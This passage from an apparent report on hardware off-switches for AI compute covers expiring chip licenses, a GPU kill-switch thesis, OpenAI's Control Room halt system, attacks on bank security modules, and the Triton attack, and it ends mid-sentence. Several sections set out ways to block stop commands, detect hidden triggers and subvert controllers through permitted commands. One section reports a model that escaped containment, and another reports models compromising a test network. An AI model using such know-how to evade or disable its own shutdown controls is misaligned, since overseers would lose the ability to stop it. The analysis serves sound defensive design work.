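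The two captures are therefore good evidence of how destruction by hand goes wrong, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them because the total number of captures is unknown. There is even less public evidence about anti-tamper devices. The office that had lost about 30 systems knew that someone wanted to reverse engineer its technology, but GAO did not disclose in its review whether anyone had succeeded.

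## Stop commands and permissions that expire

A stop command works only if it arrives, so someone who wants to keep a system running will block it. An expiring permission stops the system unless somebody renews it, so someone who wants to shut down a competitor's system will block the renewals.

### Pay-TV cards that missed their cancellation

Satellite TV operators gave each subscriber a smartcard that computed the keys for the channels the subscriber had paid for. According to *Tamper Resistance*, operators of some early systems sent every subscriber a card that opened all the channels. After an introductory period, they broadcast messages that canceled the channels each subscriber had not bought.

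Some customers put a device between the card and the decoder that discarded any message addressed to the card. They could then cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. They needed access only to their own equipment and did not have to break the card or its encryption. Others used the same kind of attack on the German phone card system, and people sold handmade cards in brothels and in hostels for asylum seekers.

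Authentication would not have helped the operators, because the messages were genuine. Repeating the messages would not have helped either, because the device could discard every copy. Satellite broadcasts are also one-way, so operators could not tell which cards had received the cancellation.

The industry later gave each card several keys or algorithms and used only some of them at a time. When pirate cards appeared, the operator broadcast a command that made legitimate cards switch to unused keys or algorithms. The pirates' customers lost their picture until the pirates repeated their attack and distributed an update. A subscriber who blocked this command would have lost the picture too. The method worked until an analyst found a way to read the unused keys out of a card's memory.

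### A chip that runs out of permission

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes an expiring permission for accelerators. The reason is much the same as with the TV cards: nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. The design puts thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, into every chip. Each block controls a piece of logic the chip cannot work without.

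When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the logic it controls does nothing. The block generates a challenge, a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to an authorizer such as a regulator. If the authorizer approves, it signs the challenge with a private key and sends back the signature, which serves as the license. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for each operation it allows and halts the logic again when the allowance reaches zero.

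Each license is valid for only one challenge, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The block needs only the public key to check a signature, so the chip holds no secret that would help an intruder forge a license. An HSM needs its sensors and erasing circuits because it does contain secret keys. The owner carries the messages in both directions, but discarding them, as the TV customers did, would only stop the chip.

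The allowance counts operations, so the chip does not need a clock that an owner could slow down. A license for *q* operations lasts *q*/*r* seconds if the block performs *r* operations per second. At a hypothetical billion operations per second, a one-day license would cover 86,400 × 10⁹ = 8.64 × 10¹³ operations. A chip running at half speed would take two days to use them up, and an idle chip would not use any. The authorizer would therefore need to limit how much unused allowance an owner could save.

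The countdown needs protection from tampering. Some early payphone cards relied on the phone to supply the voltage for deducting units. *Tamper Resistance* reports that cardholders blocked this supply with sticky tape and got unlimited calls, until makers moved the voltage source inside the card. Petrie suggests giving each block several redundant counters so that an attacker would have to alter more than one.

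### Why the design needs thousands of blocks

Petrie's design spreads security blocks through the whole chip so that an attacker can't bypass them all at a single point. Weapons designers buried PALs inside the warhead for the same reason. A block might add numbers, or send data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If even a few blocks fail, the whole computation goes wrong. An attacker would have to get past most of them without damaging the logic next to them, and altering even one circuit on a modern chip takes expensive equipment.

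Petrie argues that this design forces an attacker to succeed thousands of times on every chip, whereas attackers usually need to succeed only once. The argument holds only if every path through the chip passes through several blocks, so Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure that no program could run entirely on unguarded paths.

The argument also assumes that an attacker must defeat each block separately. Thousands of identical blocks would share any design error or any weakness in the signature algorithm. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that resist attacks by quantum computers and some that don't depend on random numbers.

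One kind would use no cryptography. The manufacturer would store 10,000 secret bits in the block and give the authorizer a copy. Each license would consist of 50 of those bits, chosen by the challenge. Petrie assumes monthly licenses and allows for about 100 over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded all of them would know about half of the next license and have to guess the other 25 bits. With an enforced delay of one second per guess, trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities would take 388 days. A successful forgery would give that block one more month of use.

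### Checking the arithmetic

Most of a standard block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as Nvidia's H100, the share is

40,000 × 10,000 / (80 × 10⁹) = 0.005,

or 0.5%, as the paper reports. This is a share of the transistors. The share of the chip's area would be the same only if the blocks were as densely packed as everything else, and the chip would also need circuits to collect the challenges and distribute the licenses.

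Another of the paper's calculations contains an error. To estimate how often a challenge might repeat, Petrie counts the licenses that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would use over five years, at two licenses per block per day:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹².

The paper gives 36 × 10¹², which would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. With the correct figure, the chance that a new challenge matches an old one is 3.65 × 10¹² / 2¹²⁸, or about 10⁻²⁶, not 10⁻²⁵ as in the paper. Both are negligible. A faulty random number generator would be a much more serious problem, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

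The paper also estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of challenges. At 16 bytes each, 1,000 challenges take up 16 kilobytes and 10,000 take up 160 kilobytes. Petrie notes that sending this data out could raise concerns about leaks, especially in data centers that are cut off from the internet. If 100,000 chips each sent one set of challenges, between 1.6 and 16 gigabytes of random numbers would leave the building. An inspector could not tell them by sight from encrypted data, which might include parts of a model's weights.

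Petrie's proposal is still only a design, with no reported chip or prototype. Petrie warns that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take even longer to replace older ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, describes Petrie's as the most detailed design for a hardware off-switch, but describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical.

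### The Princeton kill switch

Petrie's main concern is a well-funded group trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips without permission. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that existing proposals for hardware controls focus on people who should not have the chip and neglect the possibility that the AI model running on it is the threat. A model on a properly licensed chip can misbehave until the license expires, or longer if the authorizer doesn't notice and keeps renewing the license.

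*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, describes a stop command for GPUs running AI models. A monitor outside the GPU watches the system and sends a 64-byte trigger to intervene. A small circuit on the chip checks for the trigger in data on its way to memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the model. The circuit authenticates the trigger with a secret key, uses a counter to reject copies of old triggers, and then disables or slows the GPU.

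Forzani wrote the circuit for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, in a form that can be simulated before a chip is made. In tests, it authenticated triggers correctly, rejected repeats, and switched between its states as intended. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, or just under a microsecond on a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz. The cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, or roughly the space of two of Petrie's blocks on a chip the size of an H100.

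These results show that the circuit can be small and fast, but the safety of the whole system depends on assumptions that were not tested. The monitor has to recognize danger and stay outside the model's control, and the trigger has to reach the circuit. The key also has to stay secret even though it is stored on the chip, a weakness that Petrie's main design avoids.

Forzani hid the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences by encoding it in the numbers a language model uses to represent their meaning. The disguise was imperfect because a statistical test of how predictable the text is could pick out the sentences, and the program that decodes them ran differently from normal use of a model. Forzani lists both as problems for future work. An opponent who can recognize a stop command may be able to block it, as the pay-TV customers did.

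### OpenAI's 35 seconds

Companies that run AI models on their own machines don't need to hide the stop command. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, explains how the company tries to contain its models from training to release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks and stops models across its research computers, halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

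日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains the delay. The machines that run the models check whether each job has permission to continue and store the answer for a short time, so a job can continue after a halt order until the stored permission expires. Control Room therefore works much like a permission that expires after about half a minute. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. The machines running the models enforce the halt, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs.

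The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. In September 2026, an automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until a person ended it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Control Room also belongs to OpenAI, so it can protect the company from its models but cannot force the company to stop. Petrie's design would give that power to whoever held the signing keys.

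### What a short license costs

A 35-second permission is practical when one company owns both the machines and the permission service, and they share a fast network. An outside authorizer would probably have to issue permissions that last longer.

Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips, each with a license that lasts for a time *L*. Each chip renews its license just as the old one expires, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. If the authorizer refuses all further renewals, a chip can keep running for up to *L*, or *L*/2 on average. If the licensing service fails for a time *D* that is shorter than *L*, a fraction *D*/*L* of the chips will lose permission to run before it recovers.

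In one such failure, on July 9, 2025, a faulty code change at OpenAI disrupted a system that manages workloads, and the incident lasted 55 minutes. The table compares an outage of that length with one of three days.

| License | Longest run after refusal | Average run after refusal | Chips stopped by a 55-minute outage | Chips stopped by a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 9,167 | 10,000 |
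| Daily | 24 hours | 12 hours | 382 | 10,000 |
| Monthly (30 days) | 30 days | 15 days | 13 | 1,000 |

With hourly licenses, a fault that lasts less than an hour stops almost the whole data center. Monthly licenses nearly eliminate that problem, but they let a forbidden system run for two weeks on average. Even one stopped chip would halt a training run that needs all 10,000, so renewing all the licenses together would be better for such a run. A 55-minute outage would then have a 92% chance of interrupting the run with hourly licenses, about 4% with daily ones and 0.1% with monthly ones.

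Owners could also renew early. A chip that renews its daily license every 12 hours always has at least 12 hours of permission left, so an outage shorter than that cannot stop it. But it will also run for at least 12 hours after a refusal. When no license arrives, the chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a network failure, so any extra time that protects it from outages also delays the stop.

Petrie accepts this delay and recommends licenses that last long enough, perhaps days, for the owner to restore communication some other way. In an emergency, satellite links or couriers with storage devices could carry the challenges and licenses. A delay of days seems reasonable for stopping a training run that would take months, but it is much too long to keep a model from copying itself. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so even a one-hour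 license could expire too late.

A designer can combine a stop command with a permission that expires. The command stops the system within seconds if it arrives. If an opponent blocks it, the system can keep running only until the current permission expires, which is at most one permission period. Each permission can last long enough for the system to keep running through ordinary outages.

Another way to reduce the harm from an outage is to slow the chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. In *The AI Kill Switch*, another Princeton thesis, Malek (2026) used a simulated GPU to look for where cutting resources would be most effective. He chose the shared memory inside the chip and designed a circuit that takes parts of it away while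 the GPU is running.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a licensing scheme from the research organization RAND in which chips drop to 1% of their performance when the license expires. This might keep a few essential services running during an outage. It is a weaker safeguard against a determined owner of many chips, since 100,000 chips at 1% have the combined computing power of 1,000 at full speed.

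### Protecting the keys that grant permission

Anyone who stole the authorizer's private key could issue unlimited licenses that every block would accept, without touching a single chip. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, no chip could get another license, and the whole fleet would stop for good once the current licenses ran out. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in HSMs, with encrypted backups in several places.

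Replacing a stolen key would be difficult because the matching public key is part of each chip's wiring. Petrie chose this design so that nobody could change the public key by accident or on purpose after manufacture, but it also prevents the authorizer from changing it after a theft. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips. To keep one stolen key from unlocking more than 10,000 chips out of a million, the authorizer would need at least 100 keys. It would also have to store them separately, or a thief might take them all at once.

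The other protection is shared control, which requires several parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. Suppose five organizations each hold a share, and any three can issue licenses. A thief needs three shares, and the authorizer can lose two and still issue licenses. If each share had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of thieves getting three or more that year would be about 1 in 100,000. The same calculation applies to accidental loss. A real thief would target several shares, so the true risk of theft is probably higher.

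The number of shares required also determines who can stop the chips. Under the three-of-five rule, three organizations have to refuse before the licenses run out. If all five had to agree, any one could shut down every chip by refusing, or disable them all permanently by losing its share. Petrie leaves open who the authorizers should be, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities.

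Banks have used shared control for decades, with discouraging results. With early HSMs, banks kept the master key on a memory chip that an employee could pocket, or on paper that anyone could copy. In response, they split the key into two or three parts and kept them in different departments' safes. *Tamper Resistance* reports that managers often handed all the parts to the maintenance engineer to avoid typing them in themselves. One dishonest engineer had the custodians enter their parts on a laptop that recorded every keystroke. Anderson also found paper master keys for a cash machine in a branch's correspondence file, where any of the staff could have read them.

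Chip licenses would require too many signatures for people to approve each use of the key. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need a billion signatures for every round of licenses. Daily licenses would require about 11,600 signatures per second, and hourly ones about 278,000. Custodians could meet to set the policy, but automatic systems would have to do the signing, with constant access to the keys. An attacker might then try to get those systems to sign licenses the custodians never approved, without stealing the keys.

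## Attacks through software, permitted commands and people

Attackers have long been able to make HSMs do things their owners never approved, without stealing a key. The best modules are publicly known to have failed in this way, through programming errors, or through misuse by people with legitimate access. None of these failures required drilling into a working module, so its sensors had nothing to detect.

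### Valid commands in an unexpected order

A bank's HSM encrypts and checks PINs, and makes and exchanges keys, when a program on the bank's ordinary computers sends it a command. The commands it accepts make up its application programming interface (API). *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that an attacker could extract secrets by sending only valid commands, in an order the designers had not foreseen.

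Bond and Anderson's targets included the Visa Security Module, which dates from the early 1980s. Visa wanted its member banks to connect their cash machines, so it had to ensure that no single employee of any bank could learn a customer's PIN. Bond and Anderson found that one programmer with access to the host computer could work out any customer's PIN, using commands meant for setting up cash machines. They found this attack by reading through the commands, and another by writing a program that traced how the commands could turn one kind of key or data into another and searched for combinations that broke the bank's rules.

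The IBM 4758 was a much newer module, but most of its users ran a banking application called the Common Cryptographic Architecture, or CCA, with about 150 commands. A programmer with access to the host could make CCA leak PINs or keys. One weakness concerned keys made of two 56-bit halves. Guessing such a key whole could take 2¹¹² trials. Because CCA did not tie the two halves together, an attacker could search for them separately, which takes at most

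2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ trials.

That is still a large search, but Bond and Anderson found ways to reduce parts of it to about 2⁴⁰. They estimated that a home PC would take a few days to complete a search half that size against the older Visa module.

IBM saw an early draft and suggested testing keys for integrity when the module imports them. Bond and Anderson replied that the person who enters the last part of a key could prepare two complete keys, submit the honest one for testing and use the other. A test helps only if the module refuses to release any key that has not passed it. Maude-NPA's *IBM CCA API*, a page in a collection of protocols modeled for formal checking, lists five versions of the CCA protocol designed to avoid Bond's attack. According to *Tamper Resistance*, IBM also fixed some of the bugs the Cambridge group had found in its successor module, the 4765.

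### What failed in the 4758

The Cambridge researchers broke CCA, an application running on the IBM 4758, without breaching the module's enclosure. *Tamper Resistance* describes the module's operating system as formally verified, meaning that someone had proved mathematically that it met its specification.

Owners did not have to run CCA. IBM supplied it as one of two ready-made applications for customers who did not want to write their own, according to the RPOW documentation hosted by the Nakamoto Institute. RPOW was a program that validated and signed digital tokens inside a 4758.

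The module's government certificate followed the same division, covering the hardware and the software that starts and configures it, according to IBM's security policy (IBM 2000). Anyone who added an application and wanted it validated had to submit it for a separate evaluation. A bank could therefore own a module certified at the highest level and still lose PINs through software that the certificate did not cover.

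The distinction matters to somebody designing an off-switch. The 4758 is good evidence that a mesh and an erasing circuit can protect whatever program is inside, but can't correct a program that reveals secrets on request.

### Two modules that gave up their private keys

The Luna CA3, made by Chrysalis-ITS, was an HSM built as a removable computer card. Certification authorities, which vouch for identities online, used it to store their private keys. In *Unwrapping the Chrysalis*, Bond, Cvrček and Murdoch (2004) first opened a card that had stopped working. They found a red, glue-like substance inside rather than a block of epoxy.

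Understanding the card's software was much harder than opening the case. It had more than a thousand subroutines, which filled about 1,700 pages when listed, and after several weeks the team had identified the purpose of only a couple. They eventually found undocumented functions that let them misuse the card's backup feature. The feature was meant to copy keys only to another genuine Luna card, but the team used it to extract the private keys in readable form.

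This attack required the authority of the Security Officer, the person who sets up the card and controls its policy. *Tamper Resistance* calls the substitute key "unauthenticated", which is correct in that the card did not check whether the key came from Chrysalis. But a thief without the Security Officer's authority could not have loaded it. Many owners could reasonably regard the attack as a way to move their own keys to another product. It would be a serious failure for an off-switch that must work against its owner, because the owner appoints the Security Officer. *Tamper Resistance* mentions no response from the maker.

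In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, security researchers at the cryptocurrency company Ledger, attacked a Gemalto module, the SafeNet ProtectServer. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the server containing the module but had no password for the module itself. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports 14 flaws, all errors in how the software handled memory. The researchers could obtain every secret key, make the module's future keys predictable, and install a backdoor that survived a full software update.

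The module encrypted its sensitive data under a single key held in a physical component, much like the key hierarchies described earlier. The encryption gave no protection once the attackers' code was running inside the module, because that code could retrieve the key. The program that handled external messages also had full privileges, so one exploitable error in it was enough to expose everything else.

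Gemalto confirmed on June 10, 2019, that the flaws affected its product, and fixed them. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer security team, warned that similar backdoors might already exist in modules used in critical infrastructure. Owners who installed the update still could not be sure that nobody had exploited the flaws earlier. Such a backdoor in an off-switch could go unnoticed until someone tried to stop the system.

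Ledger adds that outside teams seldom examine HSMs, because the devices are expensive and their owners keep them in secure places. The small number of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that the software in other modules is sound.

### Why dangerous commands survive

Even a module in a completely sealed enclosure must accept commands to be useful, and each command has to work with equipment that banks already own. Bond and Anderson counted more than 600,000 cash machines from over a dozen makers, run by perhaps 20,000 banks, and judged that changes to such a system might be "next to impossible". CCA had to be compatible with IBM's older 3848 and do much of what the Visa module did. It largely inherited its flaws from such devices, and *Tamper Resistance* says most other modules were worse.

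New commands can also create weaknesses. Visa occasionally required modules to support a new payment feature, which could introduce the same weakness into every manufacturer's products. In *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA*, Adida, Bond and colleagues (2005) found that two recently added commands for secure messages exposed secret keys and PINs, four years after the first published attacks on CCA.

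Some makers now give a module two APIs, an internal one that they try to keep clean and an external one that provides whatever the customer's industry requires. The software between them still has to anticipate every harmful combination of external commands, which is the problem the designers started with. According to *Tamper Resistance*, many banks buy expensive HSMs to satisfy formal requirements and in practice rely on other controls to keep attackers away from them. Some firms sell firewalls for HSMs.

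### People with legitimate access

Maintenance engineers work on the same module repeatedly, and a short time alone with it is enough to defeat a core protected only by epoxy, according to *Tamper Resistance*. A tamper-sensing mesh makes this attack much harder, but it does not prevent managers from giving the engineer every part of the master key, as they habitually do.

Anderson blames that habit partly on status. Many senior men considered typing women's work, and even now they think technical work is beneath them. He also doubts that anyone reads the manual. Suppose each of two custodians has an independent 1% chance of being dishonest. The chance that both are is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If they save a few minutes of typing by giving both parts of the key to an engineer who also has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the risk rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100.

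Separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task between people so that nobody can complete it alone, works well against one dishonest employee if everyone else follows the rules. It doesn't prevent collusion, and it fails if someone can get the same result without any part of the key, as the programmers on the host computers could.

Dividing a task among more people can make collusion easier. CCA let a bank split a key into three or more parts, but it gave every holder after the first the same permission, so the first holder and any one of the others could together enter a key of their choosing. Bond and Anderson also considered having every user test a key before using it, but then any user could collude with any holder. Three holders and 20 users make 60 such pairs, and 5 holders and 40 users make 200.

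They recommend an older procedure as a model of good practice. Three officials stand around the module while someone inserts a physical key. The module prints three parts of a new key, each with the same check value, and the officials take them to the other bank. The key becomes active there only if the combined parts match that value. This procedure is practical because the module has its own terminal and printer. The 4758, by contrast, was a card inside a PC, so its management commands could pass through a machine exposed to viruses and network attacks.

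The bank also has to trust everyone with access to IBM's root keys, which authenticate the cards. The RPOW documentation at the Nakamoto Institute points out that IBM employees, or others who gained access to the keys, could steal or misuse them. They could then pass off a card with no real protection as genuine, and a remote user would not notice.

### Triton, 2017

In 2017 attackers used malware called Triton against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) identifies the target as the plant's safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that starts a safe shutdown in an emergency. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees.

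The attackers got into the plant's computer networks and moved through them until they reached the safety system. Triton worked only on particular software versions of one model of Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. It changed the software running in the controllers and gave the attackers complete remote control. They could have prevented a shutdown during an emergency, which could have killed people.

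Instead, bugs in Triton caused an anomaly that several of the controllers detected, and the plant automatically shut down to a safe state. The investigation uncovered the attackers and their malware. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

The plant's shutdown system was sensibly designed to stop the plant when its controllers had a fault. If the plant had kept running through such faults, the attackers might have had time to correct their mistakes. But the FBI's account gives no reason to think that the controllers would have detected better-written attack code. This case is evidence that someone with a government's resources will attack an off-switch, but a single case can't show how often such attacks succeed.

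Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in a controller version released in June 2018, about ten months after the August attack. Nearly four years after that release, the FBI warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use. It advised plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and lock the controllers in cabinets. Where other systems need data from the controllers, a one-way gateway can let the data out without letting anything in. Operators should also get an alarm whenever a controller's key switch is in the programming position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended removing the key and storing it securely.

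### An opponent that starts with software access

The attackers at the petrochemical plant had to break into a network before they could interfere with the plant's shutdown system. An AI agent working for a company may already be on the company's network, with an account and permission to run programs. It would not need to touch the hardware to attempt attacks like those on CCA or the Gemalto module. The commands that reach an AI off-switch therefore deserve at least as much attention as its physical enclosure.

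Current models are also very capable attackers. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

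Those conditions favored the model in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for and responding to intruders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the model less to search but also fewer ways in. A setup error also gave the model more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although the model had no login credentials.

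The setup error is a good reason to discount the result when assessing the threat from criminals on the internet. It matters much less for an AI system that a company has deployed on its own network, since that system would have inside access anyway. The absence of defenders is more important here, because an alert security team might notice something during those 15 hours. The target was also an ordinary company network, so the test is only indirect evidence about HSMs and emergency-shutdown controllers.

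The institute had not deliberately left a weakness for the models to find. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks. Such models seem well suited to searching for a harmful sequence of permitted commands. Bond and Anderson had already done part of that work in 2001, using what they called crude formal methods.

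### Few commands, a separate processor, verified code

Bond and Anderson call the gradual accumulation of functions "one of the great enemies of security". A module that accepts *n* commands allows *n*³ sequences of three, not counting variations in the data sent with them. CCA's 150 commands allow 3,375,000 such sequences. An off-switch might need only four commands, which would stop the system, renew its permission, report its state and update the controller's software. Four commands allow 64 such sequences, few enough for a person to check each one.

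A short command list does not guarantee security. Bond and Anderson extracted the master key from a Prism module in an experiment, although its basic set had only about 25 commands. They estimated that the attack needed a few hours of access. Companies widely used Prism modules in prepaid electricity systems, where the meter cuts off the supply when the customer's credit runs out. The meter is therefore an off-switch that acts when a permission expires, and its security depends on modules of this kind. The flaw was in how the module let people load the parts of the master key, so even a four-command controller would need its setup procedure checked carefully.

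Putting the controller on its own processor keeps the main system from changing the controller's code directly. But the Triton attackers reached the safety controllers over a network, so the separation has to include the controller's connections and any computer that can reprogram it. A one-way gateway is enough for reporting the controller's state, but orders to stop still need a way in. A terminal attached to the controller, like the one on the Visa module, would avoid the network, but somebody would have to be in the building to use it. A company that wants to stop a model within seconds, from anywhere, has to accept a connection that an attacker might also use.

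Formal verification could have helped greatly with the Gemalto module, since a proof can rule out the kind of memory errors that Campana and Bédrune found. It is less reliable against a flaw like CCA's, because a program can match its specification while the specification permits a harmful sequence of commands. The command set therefore needs its own analysis, as the Maude-NPA collection provides for CCA. Neither kind of proof covers a custodian who gives away a key.

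Errors that get past all this have to be fixed, so the update command is the hardest one to leave out. In the Gemalto module, a flaw in the update process let the researchers install software that the manufacturer had not signed. A controller with no update command would be safe from that attack, but any mistake in its code would last as long as the hardware.

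## How resistance is rated and what attacks have cost

Calling a device tamper-resistant means little without specifying who will attack it and how much they can spend. Weingart wanted designers to match each protection to attacks of similar complexity and cost, so that even makers of modest systems could afford some defense. To make that match, buyers can use laboratory ratings based on published criteria and, sometimes, reports from people who have broken devices about what they needed to do it.

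### Three kinds of attacker

When IBM launched the 4753 module, it sorted attackers into three classes. "Clever outsiders" are intelligent but may not know the system well, have only moderately sophisticated equipment, and tend to look for an existing weakness. "Knowledgeable insiders" have specialized training, may have access to most of the system, and often own very good instruments. "Funded organizations" can assemble teams of specialists, some of them insiders, and give them the most advanced tools available.

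According to *Tamper Resistance*, a typical microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) is designed to stop clever outsiders, the early 4753 to stop knowledgeable insiders, and the 4758 to stop funded organizations.

Anderson considers the scheme dated because outsiders can now rent the equipment that once distinguished a funded organization. Funded organizations now include commercial rivals and university teams as well as national laboratories. His own group had mathematicians, physicists, programmers and former bankers, and friendly manufacturers gave it samples of their competitors' products to break. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) describes defeating a Raspberry Pi chip while working as an intern, using a setup that cost about $250,000.

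### The gap between levels 3 and 4

FIPS 140 rates the module instead of the attacker. Level 1 requires little more than production-grade parts. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals. Level 3 requires a stronger enclosure and a module that erases its keys when somebody opens a cover. A level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction. IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4.

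The steps between these levels are very unequal. IBM's engineers originally proposed six levels, and the US government adopted the first three as levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as level 4. *Tamper Resistance* calls the gap between levels 3 and 4 huge and reports that experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. From the 1990s until 2019, manufacturers designed many of the better commercial modules to fall within this gap, which the industry called "level 3.5" or "3+".

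A buyer therefore can't tell from a level 3 certificate whether a module barely passed or almost reached level 4. A law requiring level 3 for off-switches would admit some weak devices, while one requiring level 4 would exclude many strong ones.

Critics also complained that FIPS 140 did not cover buffer overflows (a kind of memory error) or harmful sequences of permitted commands. Attackers used these methods to get into the Gemalto module and IBM's banking software. The standard also did not cover some ways of reading secrets from a device's power use or radio emissions.

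Certificates also lapse for administrative reasons. Under NIST's timetable for moving to FIPS 140-3, September 21, 2026 was the last day that certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 could be active. They were then to move to a historical list, though agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems. A lapse of this kind is not evidence about a module's hardware.

### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria, a standard that lets governments recognize one another's security evaluations, rates attacks on a product by difficulty. Evaluators score each attack on five factors and add up the points.

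| Factor | No points | More points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day | 4 for up to a month, 17 for up to six months |
| Expertise | Layman | 3 for proficient, 6 for expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the device | Unlimited | 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | Standard | 4 for specialized, 7 for custom-built, 9 for several custom-built tools |

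An attack that scores below 10 needs only a basic attacker. Scores of 14 to 19 count as moderate and 20 to 24 as high. To pass the most demanding analysis, a product must withstand every attack that scores below 25.

In a 2002 attack, Anderson and Sergei Skorobogatov mounted a photographic flashgun on a laboratory microscope and used its light to cause faults in chosen transistors of a chip. Scored informally, the attack would get 6 points for expertise and 4 for specialized equipment. They had no secret documents and could work on their own chips for as long as they liked, so the remaining points depend only on time. If the work took up to a month, the total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, which is moderate. If it took up to six months, the total is 27, which is more than the strictest analysis requires a product to withstand.

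Once the attack was public, someone who was only proficient might have repeated it within a day using the same equipment. That scores 3 + 4 = 7, even though the chip is the same. Smartcard evaluators therefore score discovering an attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores.

Adding up the points also makes very different obstacles interchangeable. Secret design documents can contribute 11 of the 25 points, but a single leak removes those points for every device. Specialized equipment adds 4 points, but some of it has become easy to rent.

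A new attack can suddenly make even a careful rating obsolete. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced differential power analysis, which recovers keys from tiny variations in the current a chip draws. Every smartcard then on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable, and the industry spent about two years developing countermeasures. For this reason, Weingart advised repeating every evaluation periodically.

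### From $20 million to $30,000

In 1986 Anderson, then a banker, asked a smartcard salesman why the device was secure. The salesman said that the machinery needed to make one cost $20 million. Industry executives later told Anderson that no customer would pay for serious security until about 1995. Until then, the makers relied on small circuits, obscure designs and the scarcity of chip-testing tools.

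The price of making a card was a poor guide to the price of attacking one. By 2020 anyone could rent a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and rebuild circuits with a precision of a few tens of nanometers, for about $100 an hour. Chinese laboratories charged 30 cents per logic gate to reverse engineer a chip. For a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates that comes to

100,000 × $0.30 = $30,000.

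The buyer gets a simulator of the whole chip without having to understand the design in detail, and can use it to look for weaknesses. Cloning a card also requires the contents of its memory. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Skorobogatov and Chris Woods found a way to read these contents directly with a recent electron microscope. Their method could recover 256K of memory from a typical security chip with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. Weingart had predicted such an attack in 2000.

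Laser equipment has also become cheaper. Tom's Hardware reports that a state-of-the-art commercial laser station for causing faults in chips costs up to $150,000, and that cheaper but still effective ones start at around $10,000. At the time, two hackers were about to publish plans for one costing roughly $500.

### The RP2350 challenges

Raspberry Pi invited the public to break the RP2350, a microcontroller it launched in August 2024. The company stored a 128-bit secret in write-once memory, locked the chip, and offered $10,000 to the first person to read the secret within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

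Four valid entries arrived, and Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, its announcement of the results in January 2025, says it paid each of them the full $20,000. All four needed physical access to the chip:

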